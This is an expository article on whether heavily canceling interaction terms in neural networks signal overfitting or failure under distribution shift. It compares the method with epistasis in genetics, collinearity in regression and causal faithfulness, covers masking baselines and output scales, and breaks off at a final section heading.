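# Do large canceling interaction terms in a neural network warn of failure under distribution shift?

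## What interaction terms are and what it means for them to cancel

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are tuned during training to fit a collection of examples. Given an input such as a photograph or a sentence, the trained network returns a score. People often try to explain the score by dividing it among the parts of the input, but this fails when the effect of one part depends on the others. For example, the words "not" and "good" affect the score of a film review differently together than they do separately. An interaction term is the amount that a group of parts acting together contributes to the output, beyond what the smaller groups within it contribute.

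Interaction terms can be positive or negative, and sometimes large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel, leaving a modest output. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has computed these terms for image classifiers and language models in many papers, and interprets the cancellation as a sign that a network has fitted quirks of its training data. Geneticists compute the same quantities for mutations, and their experience is relevant to how far to trust that interpretation.

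### Masking and the baseline

The calculation takes one input and masks different parts of it. Each part that can be masked, such as an image patch or a word, is called an input variable. Most networks need an input of the usual shape, so the researcher replaces a masked variable with a fixed stand-in, called the baseline, rather than deleting it. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the average colour of all pixels in all images for masked image patches, and a special mask token for text. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) masks images by overwriting a block of the intermediate values that an early layer computes. For three-dimensional objects made of points, it moves the points of the masked part to the centre of the object.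 These baselines are all meant to represent missing information, and the interaction terms depend on which one is used.

An exact calculation has to run the network on all 2^n masked versions of an input with n variables, so n has to be small. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, pick ten meaningful words from each prompt, leave the other words in place as a fixed background, and run the language model 1,024 times. The network's output also has to be expressed as a single number. The Shanghai group mostly uses the log odds of the correct class or of a chosen next word, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class or word.

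v(T) denotes the network's output when the variables in the set T are present and all others are set to their baseline values. So v(∅) is the output for the fully masked input, and v(N) is the output for the intact one.

### The AND coefficient

For a set S of input variables, the AND coefficient is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. Other names for it are the Möbius coefficient and the Harsanyi dividend, the latter after John Harsanyi, who used it in a 1963 paper on bargaining. The "AND" refers to the way the term behaves: it counts toward the output only when every variable in S is present, and masking any one of them removes it.

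Take an invented sentiment classifier and the two words "not" and "good".

| Words present | Output v | AND coefficient I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 |
| "good" | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
| both | −1.4 | −1.4 − (−0.5) − 2.0 + 0.2 = −2.7 |

The last line is the interaction term. The separate effects alone would give "not good" a score of 0.2 − 0.7 + 1.8 = 1.3, but the actual score is −1.4, and the interaction term of −2.7 is the difference.

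The four coefficients add up to −1.4, the output with both words present. With only "good" present, only the terms 0.2 and 1.8 apply, and they add up to 2.0, which is again the right output. This works on every masked version of every input. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) states this as a theorem, in which v(T) equals the sum of I(S) over all subsets S of T.

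To prove this, we can expand every I(S) in that sum and collect the copies of one output v(L), where L is a subset of T. The output appears once for each set S that contains L and is contained in T, with a plus sign if S has an even number of variables beyond those in L and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If T contains m variables that L lacks, and m is at least 1, there are as many even choices as odd ones, so the coefficients of v(L) add up to (1 − 1)^m = 0. This leaves only v(T), which appears once.

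The exact sum holds even for an untrained network or a list of random numbers, because the method only rewrites 2^n outputs as 2^n coefficients. It is therefore no evidence that a network works by detecting these groups of variables. The Shanghai group's better evidence for that is sparsity, meaning that few of the terms are large. In the networks that Zhang, Ren and Lou tested, the average number of noticeable terms per input ranged from about 10 to 79, out of roughly one or two thousand candidates. The 100 strongest terms reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs almost perfectly (R² of 0.997). Even so, the researchers grant that such terms are only one possible way to represent what a network does.

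### Order, gross strength and the cancellation ratio

The order of an interaction term is the number of variables in its set. Ten input variables give 10 terms of order 1, 45 of order 2, 252 of order 5 and one of order 10. Order-1 terms are effects of single variables, so they are hardly interactions in the everyday sense, but the same formula produces them and the literature includes them.

Gross strength is the sum of the absolute values of the terms, excluding the empty-set term, which is the score of a blank input. The cancellation ratio is the absolute value of the signed sum of the same terms, divided by their gross strength. It ranges from 0, when the terms cancel completely, to 1, when they all have the same sign. For "not good", the gross strength is 0.7 + 1.8 + 2.7 = 5.2, the signed sum is −1.6, and the ratio is 0.31. Lou and colleagues call this fraction the "uncancelled effect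 ratio".

By the exact-sum property, the signed sum is always v(N) − v(∅), the score of the intact input minus the score of the blank one. The ratio can therefore be near 0 either because the terms are very large or because the network scores this input about the same as a blank. In the second case, even small terms will look heavily cancelled, so anyone who reports the ratio should also report the gross strength.

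Most of the Shanghai papers use OR terms as well as AND terms. Suppose either of two words raises the score by 1, and having both raises it no further. The AND coefficients are then +1, +1 and −1, a partial cancellation that comes from redundancy. An OR term, which counts when at least one of its variables is present, represents the same behaviour with a single +1. The group splits the output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that gives the smallest total of absolute values, which is the gross strength. The signed sum stays fixed, apart from a small noise allowance and the weak terms the researchers discard. Their published ratios therefore show about as little cancellation as any such split allows, and computing AND coefficients alone on the same network should give lower ratios.

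### The same algebra in genetics

Geneticists call interaction "epistasis." Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024), in *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis*, define it broadly as the dependence of a mutation's effect on its genetic context. Epistasis is common, and *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* recounts experiments that found single mutations that drastically change the effects of many others throughout a protein.

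| Neural network | Genetics |
|---|---|
| input variable present | mutation present |
| input variable at its baseline | reference (wild-type) state at that site |
| output score | phenotype, a measured trait such as binding strength |
| AND coefficient | epistatic term relative to the wild type |

*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) defines the epistatic term for two mutations as (y11 − y10) − (y01 − y00), where y11 is the phenotype with both mutations and y00 is that of the wild type. The last line of the "not good" table uses this calculation, and the alternating sum continues in the same way for more mutations. The paper also describes a version that averages over all backgrounds and gives Walsh coefficients, whose values differ from those of the first version.

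The algebra is the same for words and mutations because the formula needs only one number for every subset of a collection. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2024) uses a general theorem, Möbius inversion, to derive both epistasis and the surplus that a coalition of players earns by cooperating. Once one decides to break a system into subsets, the definition of interaction follows. However, the meaning of the numbers depends on the system. A wild-type sequence is usually a working molecule, whereas a fully masked image may never have appeared in a network's training data.

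Poelwijk and colleagues work through a real example with three mutations. G330T and H372A are in a small protein domain, and T-2F is in the short peptide that the domain binds. The phenotype is the binding free energy in kilocalories per mole, where a more negative number means tighter binding.

| Mutations present | Free energy | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| none | −8.17 | (reference) |
| G330T | −7.58 | +0.59 |
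| H372A | −6.13 | +2.05 |
| T-2F | −5.96 | +2.22 |
| G330T and H372A | −6.24 | −0.70 |
| G330T and T-2F | −7.70 | −2.33 |
| H372A and T-2F | −7.67 | −3.76 |
| all three | −8.45 | +1.67 |

Each mutation alone weakens the binding, but with all three together the domain binds the peptide slightly better than the original pair did. The gross strength of the seven terms is 13.3 and the net change is −0.28, so the cancellation ratio is 0.02. Measurement noise does not explain this nearly complete cancellation, because each of the seven terms is more than three times its standard deviation. Together the mutations switch which peptide the domain prefers, and in these coordinates a switch appears as opposing terms. The protein was not fitted to a training set, so a ratio close to 0 can reflect real structure and is not enough by itself to diagnose overfitting.

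The protein example also shows that the amount of cancellation depends on how it is measured. Zhang, Ren and Lou report a "cancellation coefficient", which sums the terms within each order, adds the absolute values of those sums, and divides by the gross strength. For the protein's AND coefficients, this measure would give 1, meaning no cancellation, because the terms within each order all have the same sign. The averages they report, 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, are therefore not cancellation ratios. The cancellation ratio for the same terms can be lower than the cancellation coefficient but never higher.

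### Overfitting, memorization and distribution shift

A network overfits when it fits noise, or features peculiar to its training set, at the expense of accuracy on new data of the same kind; *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes it in similar terms. The usual symptom is that training error keeps falling while error on held-out examples from the same source stalls or rises.

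A network has memorized an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on.

Memorization, overfitting and failure under distribution shift do not always occur together. For example, a bird classifier might be trained on summer photographs, including one of a crow labeled "heron". If the network answers "heron" for that photograph, it has memorized it, but this may not affect its answers for other pictures. If learning such quirks lowers its accuracy on new summer photographs, it has overfitted. A network that does well on new summer photographs can still fail on snowy ones because it used green leaves as a cue for warblers. That cue was just as reliable in the held-out summer pictures as in the training pictures, so comparing training and test error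 would not have revealed the problem.

### The claim about canceling terms

*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) links overfitting to the emergence of "highly complex and mutually offsetting interactions", meaning high-order terms that cancel. A reader may infer that such terms also predict failure under distribution shift.

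These two claims need separate evidence. The 2025 paper makes the first claim more strongly, calling canceling terms the internal mechanism of overfitting, while Zhang, Ren and Lou write in 2026 of a strong association between overfitting and terms of medium and high order. The evidence in both works concerns new data of the same kind as the training data. The 2025 paper identifies overfitting by a widening gap between training and test loss, and the 2026 paper checks whether terms generalize by comparing two networks trained on two halves of a single image collection.

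Neither comparison involves a winter photograph. The green-leaf cue could well be a low-order, positive term that nothing cancels, and it would still fail in the snow. The second claim holds only if the canceling itself makes a network's output fragile when the data change.

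## Why cancellation might break when the data change

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) suggests in its discussion that a network may generalize poorly on an input whose terms almost cancel, even if it classifies that input with high confidence. The paper's experiments compare terms of different orders, so they do not test the effect of cancellation separately, and they do not involve distribution shift. Still, simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect trouble under a shift.

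### Small changes in large terms

Suppose a network's output of 1 is the sum of two terms, +50 and −49. If new data raise the first term by 2% and leave the second unchanged, the output doubles to 2. If the output came from a single term of +1, the same 2% increase would raise it only to 1.02.

In general, if each term changes by at most a fraction ε, the output changes by at most ε times the gross strength. As a fraction of the signed sum, that limit is ε divided by the cancellation ratio. The ratio here is 1/99, so the relative change in the output can be up to 99 times that in the terms. Real networks appear to be less extreme. The average cancellation coefficients that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2026 imply an average amplification of at least 2.7 times for language models and 4 times for image networks, and possibly much more.

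The worst case occurs only if all the changes push the output in the same direction. If 100 terms of equal size change randomly and independently, the typical effect is about a tenth of the maximum. If both terms in the example grow by 2%, the output is 51 − 49.98 = 1.02, the same as for the network with one term. The argument therefore depends on the positive and negative terms changing separately when the data change, and a low cancellation ratio is not evidence that they do.

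### A cancellation that depends on the training data

Consider the function

f = 50·x1x2x3 − 49·x1x2x4,

where each variable is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With 0 as the baseline, the AND coefficients for an input with all four features are +50 for the set {1, 2, 3} and −49 for {1, 2, 4}, and the rest are zero.

Suppose x3 indicates a yellow breast and x4 indicates green leaves, and in the training set every yellow-breasted bird sits among leaves and no other bird does. Then x3 equals x4 in every training example, and f gives the same outputs as the much simpler function x1x2x3. Other functions fit the training set equally well. The table gives their outputs when x1 and x2 are both 1.

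| Function | x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | x3 = 0, x4 = 1 | Cancellation ratio with all features present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50·x1x2x3 − 49·x1x2x4 | 1 | 50 | −49 | 0.01 |
| x1x2x3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1x2x4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½·x1x2x3 + ½·x1x2x4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Now someone photographs a yellow-breasted bird in winter, so x3 is 1 and x4 is 0. The output of f jumps from 1 to 50, because its terms cancel only when the two features occur together. If the correct rule is x1x2x3, this is an error of 49. Under that rule x1x2x4 is also wrong, by 1, even though it has no canceling terms. Both functions fail because the breast and the leaves always occurred together in the training data, and the large opposing terms make the error of f much bigger. If the correct rule were f itself, 50 would be the right answer.

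It is also unclear how training would arrive at 50 and −49. Suppose it adjusts these two coefficients directly by gradient descent, repeatedly moving each in the direction that reduces the error. Since x3 and x4 are equal in every example, both coefficients always receive the same adjustment, so the difference between them never changes. If both start near 0, both end near 0.5. A perfect correlation therefore allows large opposing terms but does not cause this kind of training to produce them. Statisticians know from linear regression that imperfect correlations are more dangerous.

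### Large opposing coefficients in regression

Linear regression predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of measurements, called predictors. When predictors are nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a linear function of the others, the data determine some combinations of the weights much better than others. For example, suppose two predictors, each scaled to variance 1, have correlation ρ and weights a and b. With n examples and noise of variance σ², the estimate of a + b has variance 2σ²/(n(1 + ρ)), while the estimate of a − b has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.99, the second variance is 199 times the first. Noise can therefore push one weight far up and the other far down with little effect on the fit.

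More data reduce this noise, but opposing weights can remain. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. With 200 examples per feature, their linear regression explained 73.8% of the variance in the training data and 73.5% in the test data, so there was almost no overfitting. Yet the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, which are nearly the same quantity, had weights of opposite sign. Some earlier studies had treated such alternating weights as a sign of overfitting. In smaller samples, ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, removed most of the alternation and still predicted well.

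Such a model can be accurate on ordinary test data and still fail after a shift. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) studied linear models that omit a small part of the true relationship, at most δ in size. They proved that the error in the weights can be as large as 2δ/γ + δ, where γ² is the variance of the predictors in the direction in which they vary least. When the predictors are nearly collinear, γ is small, so a tiny omission can cause a large error in the weights, even with unlimited data.

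They then simulated ten predictors in correlated pairs and tested the fitted models on data with different correlations. Ordinary regression had an average test error of 1.17 when the training correlation was 0.5 and 1.48 when it was 0.9. Noise alone would give an error of about 1. Raising the number of training examples from 500 to 10,000 did not help. Errors grew as the test correlation moved away from the training correlation, and all the methods performed about equally well when the test data kept the strong correlation. The simulation shows that this failure can happen, but not how often, because the researchers placed the omitted part in the direction that does the most damage. They also measured the effect of collinearity, which is not quite the same as the effect of opposing weights.

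Ecologists face this problem when they fit a model in one region or climate and apply it to another. In *Collinearity*, Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2012) compared many remedies for collinearity on simulated data, and all of them predicted worse when the correlations among the predictors changed. Whether those correlations change depends on what causes them. In the climate records they examined, some correlations drifted by 0.2 over decades or changed sign. The correlation between temperature and the dryness of the air stayed near 0.8, fluctuating by only 0.1, because a physical cause links the two.

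### Cancellation that follows from an identity

Some relationships cannot change when the data change. For example, the fractions of sand, silt and clay in a soil always add up to 100%, so terms that cancel because of this sum will cancel in any soil.

It is easy to mistake a regularity of the data for an identity, though. Dormann and colleagues mention age and date of birth as exact linear functions of each other, which is true only for people surveyed at the same time. Suppose a model fitted to a 2020 survey computes 50·(age) − 49·(2020 − birth year). If we ignore birthdays, the result is the person's age. In a 2030 survey, the same formula gives everyone's age plus 490.

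Logical rules can produce heavy cancellation that is safe. With ten redundant words instead of two, any one of which raises a score from 0 to 1, the AND coefficient is +1 for each set with an odd number of words and −1 for each nonempty set with an even number. These 1,023 terms sum to 1, so the cancellation ratio is about 0.001, a tenth of the ratio for f. But all the terms come from one rule, so the score stays between 0 and 1 whichever words occur. The same is true of parity, where the output depends on whether the number of variables present is odd or even.

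### Balanced paths in causal systems

Researchers who infer causes from statistical data have argued about a similar problem for decades. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives an example that goes back to Hesslow in 1976. Birth control pills can directly raise the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel. They also lower that risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which raises it. If the two effects are equal and opposite, the data will show no association between the pill and thrombosis. But in a group of women who could not become pregnant, only the direct effect would remain, and the association would appear.

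The usual methods rule out such cases by assuming "faithfulness", meaning that causal effects do not cancel exactly. The standard defense is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence. In a linear model with effects α and β along one path and a direct effect γ, it requires αβ = −γ, and the values that satisfy this equation have zero volume in the space of possible values. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that near-cancellation can still mislead tests on limited data. The defense also assumes that nothing sets the values to cancel, and a similar assumption makes canceling terms in a network look fragile.

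Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that evolution does set parameters to values that balance. Organisms whose internal processes balance survive and the others die out, so balanced values are far more common in living things than a random draw would suggest. Andersen's main example is sea slugs. Species in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water varies greatly, have two ion pumps that together keep the ion balance inside their muscle cells steady over a wide range of conditions. Reef species have a simpler mechanism that exchanges water and ions with the sea. It works for small changes, but in extreme conditions the animal takes in or loses too much. Regulation can therefore preserve a cancellation through a shift, but only within the range the mechanism can handle.

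Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that correlation measurements also miss strong causal connections in engineered control systems, even when the systems' parameters vary. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, uses the Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine, to argue that such regulation differs from two paths that merely cancel.

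An earlier paper by the same philosopher, *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (2017), describes a city that improves its roads. Drivers speed up, which would cause more deaths, so the city hires just enough police to offset the increase. If the city calculates how many police it needs only once, the two effects can stop canceling when conditions change. If it keeps hiring until deaths return to their old level, it can correct for changes it did not foresee.

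The large interaction terms in a trained network may cancel because training coordinated them very precisely, but nothing readjusts the parameters after training ends. The network can still contain steps that restore a balance for each new input. For example, many networks subtract the average of a group of internal values from every value in the group. If brighter light adds the same amount to all of them, the subtraction removes that amount, however large it is.

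### Masking is itself a shift

The method for finding canceling terms also changes the data. Masking every subset of features in an input that has all four produces 16 versions. In eight of them, exactly one of x3 and x4 is present, a combination that never occurs in the training data. The coefficients +50 and −49 depend on f's outputs for these eight. On the other eight, f equals x1x2x3, so masking the breast and the leaves together as one variable would give a single term of +1.

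Masking is useful in this example because removing the leaves reproduces what happens in winter and reveals the output of 50 in advance. If yellow breasts and green leaves never appear separately when the network is used, the same two terms describe behavior that will never matter. Most masks also imitate real changes poorly. Balasubramanian (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, explains that masking parts of an image typically causes a large distribution shift, because the grey or black filling is unfamiliar to the network and the outline of the mask can itself reveal the class. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) warns that an explanation can be corrupted if it relies on inputs for which the model never learned sensible behavior. A real winter photograph also differs from the original in the parts that the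 mask leaves visible, so the network will have a new set of terms for it.

Networks trained on masked inputs are a partial exception. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) used accuracy to judge how unfamiliar masked inputs were to a model, and found them much less unfamiliar to models trained on them, whichever replacement it used for the masked parts. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows why such training gives a mask a clear meaning. If the masks are chosen at random, independently of the input, the model can learn to output its average prediction over the likely values of the hidden part. A model trained this way on the bird photographs would infer hidden leaves from a visible yellow breast and output 1 where f outputs 50. Its terms would then reflect this correlation in the training data and would not show what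 happens when a winter photograph breaks it.

Large canceling terms can thus come from a fragile correlation, a harmless rule or the masking procedure. The cancellation ratio does not distinguish among these causes, so anyone who finds such terms also has to find out why they cancel.

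## Choosing the variables, the baseline and the output scale

Some canceling terms come from the researcher's choices of which parts of the input to mask, what to replace them with, and which number to use as the output. This section begins with the output scale because geneticists have long studied its effects.

### How a smooth curve becomes a set of interactions

Suppose a network has three input variables. Its output is 1 when all three are masked, and each variable that is present doubles it, so the output with k variables present is 2^k. By the binomial theorem, the AND coefficient of a set of s variables is (2 − 1)^s = 1. All seven nonempty sets therefore have a coefficient of 1, and the three-way interaction looks as strong as the effect of any single variable. The base-2 logarithm of the output is k, so on that scale each variable contributes 1 and every interaction is zero.

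Now suppose the output levels off instead, and each variable that is present halves the remaining distance to 1. When k variables are present, the output is 1 − 2^(−k).

| Order | Number of terms | Doubling, raw output | Doubling, log output | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1 | +1 | +1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1/8 |

The saturating terms alternate in sign, so they partly cancel. The cancellation ratio is 0.37 with three variables and 0.018 with ten. With ten variables, the gross strength is 5 at order 1, 15 at order 3 and only 0.001 at order 10. All ten variables do the same simple thing, although the network could be mistaken for one full of opposing high-order rules.

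This kind of cancellation is also robust. By the previous section's arithmetic, a ratio of 0.018 means that a small relative change in the terms can produce a relative change up to 57 times as large in the output. Suppose new data weaken every variable, so that each leaves 51% of the remaining distance instead of 50%. The order-1 terms fall by 2% and the higher-order terms change by more, but the output falls by only 0.02%, because all the terms follow the same curve and change together. The cancellation also disappears if OR terms are allowed, since 1,023 OR terms of +1/1,024 each give the same outputs.

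Geneticists call such interaction global epistasis. The effects of the mutations add up on a hidden trait, λ, and a single curve converts the trait into the measurement. The review *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* illustrates it with exp(λ) and 1 − exp(−λ). These are the doubling and saturation curves with a different base.

Antibiotic resistance provides a real example. Wistrand-Yuen, Knopp and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of high-level resistance during low-level antibiotic exposure*, built *Salmonella* strains with all 32 combinations of five mutations and measured the lowest concentration of streptomycin that stops each strain from growing. Three of the mutations give these terms:

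| Mutations | Concentration (mg/L) | Term, raw scale | Term, log2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | (reference) | (reference) |
| gidB | 32 | +28 | +3 |
| cyoB | 8 | +4 | +1 |
| nuoG | 8 | +4 | +1 |
| gidB and cyoB | 96 | +60 | +0.58 |
| gidB and nuoG | 96 | +60 | +0.58 |
| cyoB and nuoG | 16 | +4 | 0 |
| all three | 256 | +92 | −0.17 |

The three-way term is the largest on the raw scale, but on the log scale it is slightly negative and smaller in magnitude than the difference between two neighboring recorded values (96 and 128 differ by 0.42). Taking logarithms does not remove all the epistasis in this experiment, though. Multiplying the separate effects of the five mutations predicts a 36-fold increase in resistance, but the strain with all five had an increase of more than 220-fold.

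### Fitting the scale first

*Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) points out that any global nonlinearity can be written as a possibly infinite sum of high-order interaction terms, and recommends first capturing as much of the nonlinearity as possible with a single function. Interactions between particular mutations remain, whichever function is used.

Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, turned this advice into a procedure:

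1. For each mutation, average its effect over all combinations of the other mutations.
2. For each genotype, add up the averages for the mutations it carries. This gives its predicted phenotype.
3. Plot the observed phenotypes against the predictions. If the points follow a curve, the scale is nonlinear. Scatter around the curve indicates interactions between particular mutations, or noise.
4. Fit a simple increasing function to the curve.
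5. Use the inverse of that function to straighten the measurements, and compute the interaction terms again.

For step 4 they used a power transform,

P_obs = ((P_add + A)^λ − 1) / (λ·G^(λ−1)) + B,

where P_add is the prediction, G is the geometric mean of P_add + A, and the fit determines λ, A and B. When λ is 1, the curve is a straight line.

They first tried the procedure on simulated data. When they passed the effects of five purely additive mutations through a mild saturation curve, spurious interaction terms appeared up to order 4. In another simulation, which combined real interactions with a curve, straightening raised the R² between the estimated and true terms from 0.24 to 0.93.

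Sailer and Harms then reanalyzed seven published datasets, each covering all combinations of five or six mutations, with measurements including bacterial fitness, yeast growth and the binding of a protein to DNA. Five of the seven had a nonlinear scale. After the correction, all seven still had at least one statistically significant term of order 4 or higher. Terms of order 3 and above explained between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation, averaging 12.7%. Sailer and Harms had set out to see whether the high-order terms could be explained away, and were surprised that they remained. They caution that the results may not be typical, because researchers had measured and published these datasets for being interesting.

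The correction changed many terms. In a dataset on β-lactamase, an enzyme that gives bacteria antibiotic resistance, about a fifth of the interaction terms changed sign. Two large pairwise terms that the original study had treated as important for the enzyme's evolution fell to nearly zero. The curve in this dataset may come from data processing, since the original researchers had converted resistance measurements into fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. In the DNA-binding dataset, the pairwise terms before and after correction agreed closely (R² of 0.95), but the third-order terms did not (0.43). High-order terms seem especially sensitive to the scale, which matters because the warning about neural networks concerns those terms.

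A power transform bends in only one direction, so it cannot fit an S-shaped curve. Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018) instead fitted a flexible increasing curve to published data on three proteins. All three had strongly nonlinear scales. Additive effects and the curve accounted for virtually all the measured variation in some of the proteins, but substantial interactions between particular mutations remained in others. Later software has made such fits routine. *MAVE-NN* fitted an additive trait and a curve to 1,045 single and 530,737 double mutants of the small protein domain GB1 in about five minutes. *MoCHI* estimates the curve and the pairwise interactions together, so the curve does not have to be correct before the interactions are estimated.

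However, a flexible enough curve can hide real interactions. Sailer and Harms note that fitting a polynomial of high enough order would attribute all the variation to the scale and none to epistasis. They recommend using standard model-selection tests to choose the simplest adequate curve.

Geneticists still disagree about how much apparent interaction to attribute to the output scale. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalyzed 20 datasets using a model with single effects, pairwise interactions and one S-shaped curve. The model explained a median of 96% of the variance, and over 92% in every dataset. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) responded to an earlier version in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They objected that many of the datasets already recorded free energies, and that fitting a curve to these could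 distort the biology because there is no known biochemical reason for free energy to depend on a hidden additive trait through a curve. Park and colleagues reply that instruments measure free energy only within a limited range, and that this alone bends the scale. Settling the question for a particular dataset requires knowing how the measurement works. This is easier for a neural network, because the formula that produces the output is known exactly.

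### Interactions that no increasing scale can remove

Some interactions can be established without choosing a scale. Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, worked out when the ranking of the outputs alone implies an interaction. An increasing change of scale, such as from probability to log odds, keeps the ranking the same, so an interaction implied by the ranking is present on all such scales.

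In the "not good" example, adding "good" raised the score of the blank input from 0.2 to 2.0 but lowered the score from −0.5 to −1.4 when "not" was present. Increasing rescalings of the output cannot turn a rise into a fall, so this interaction is not an artifact of the scale. Two variables give four outputs, which can be ranked in 24 ways. In 16 of these rankings, the order alone implies an interaction and determines its sign. The other eight, which include the rankings in the doubling and saturation examples, are compatible with an interaction of either sign or with none.

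For three variables, we list the eight outputs from highest to lowest and mark each one "e" if an even number of variables is present and "o" if the number is odd. The ranking implies a three-way interaction exactly when, reading down the list, the count of one letter never falls below the count of the other. If that letter is "e", for example, each "o" output can be paired with a different, higher "e" output, so all four differences have the same sign.

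The protein with three mutations from the first section gives the sequence o o e o e e e o, from highest energy to lowest. Counting from the left, there are more o's than e's at first, but fewer by the seventh place. The three-way term of +1.67 could therefore disappear on another increasing scale, but only if that scale stretched the gap between the two lowest energies about sevenfold relative to the other gaps. The three pairwise terms all pass the test, so they keep their signs on every increasing scale.

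The test rarely determines the sign of a high-order term. A random ranking determines the sign of the highest-order term with probability 2/(2^(n−1) + 1), which is 40% for three variables, 22% for four and 0.4% for ten. Failing to determine the sign of a ten-variable term is therefore almost uninformative. Even so, Crona and colleagues found higher-order interactions in data on HIV, a malaria parasite, a fungus and β-lactamase. *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics* (Carlson, Andrews and Simons, 2025) also uses rankings to separate the two kinds of epistasis, with GB1 as an example. For a network, the test needs no extra runs because the researcher has already computed all the outputs.

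### Probability, log odds or logit

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a class is an S-shaped function of its log odds, so switching the output between log odds and probability can create or remove interactions.

Suppose the log odds of "heron" are −3 for a blank image, and each of three patches adds 2. On the log-odds scale there are no interactions. The probabilities with zero, one, two and three patches present are 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. On the probability scale, each patch alone contributes +0.22, each pairwise interaction +0.24 and the three-way interaction −0.48. The three-way term is the largest in magnitude, and the cancellation ratio is 0.48.

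Log odds can also create interactions. If each patch instead raises the probability by 0.3, starting from 0.05, the patches don't interact on the probability scale. In log odds, the terms are +2.33, −1.09 and +2.17 for orders 1, 2 and 3. Log odds are a sensible default because many networks add up evidence before converting it into probabilities, but that sum may not be additive in the patches.

Zhang and colleagues allow either the log odds or the logit of the correct class. With only two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two logits. With more classes, they also depend on which rival class is strongest. Suppose there are three classes whose logits all start at 0, one patch raises one rival's logit by 5, and another patch raises the other rival's logit by 5. Every logit is additive in the patches, yet the log odds of the correct class have a pairwise interaction of +3.6,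 because raising the second rival's logit lowers the log odds much less once the first rival's logit is high. Using the logit alone avoids this, but a logit can show effects that make no difference to the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ranking test does not determine which of the two to use, because they can rank the masked inputs differently.

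The geneticists' procedure can be applied directly to a neural network. With ten variables, a researcher can plot all 1,024 outputs against the additive prediction and fit an increasing curve before computing any terms. If the researcher uses this curve to straighten the outputs first, the terms add up to the straightened output, so the cancellation ratio describes that output rather than the original score. To find out how far the original score might move on new data, the researcher has to convert the result back through the curve.

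### What the baseline does

We can see how the baseline affects the terms in a network that outputs the darkness of one patch multiplied by the darkness of another, where white is 0, mid-grey is 0.5 and black is 1.

| Image | Baseline | First patch | Second patch | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both patches black | white | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| both patches black | grey | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
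| both patches black | black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first black, second white | white | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first black, second white | grey | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| first black, second white | black | 0 | −1 | 0 |

For the image with one black and one white patch, only the grey baseline gives terms of opposite sign. For the image with two black patches, a black baseline hides the interaction completely, because masking a black patch with black changes nothing. An average colour avoids the extremes, but it can still resemble something the network responds to, such as fog or a grey wall. The same problem arises in genetics when effects are measured relative to one reference sequence. Park and colleagues give a two-site example in which changing the reference changes both the size and the sign of the interaction.

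A sensible check is to repeat the calculation with several baselines. For images, these could be the average colour, a blurred copy of the patch and a patch from another image; for text, a mask token and neutral words. Terms that appear with only one baseline mainly reflect that replacement. If the terms persist across baselines, the choice of baseline is less likely to have produced them, though all the replacements could still be unlike the network's training data in a similar way.

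Where the replacement happens also matters. Zhang and colleagues mask blocks in an early layer, where each value combines information from nearby pixels, so the blocks next to a masked one can still contain some of its information.

### Ten patches or every pixel

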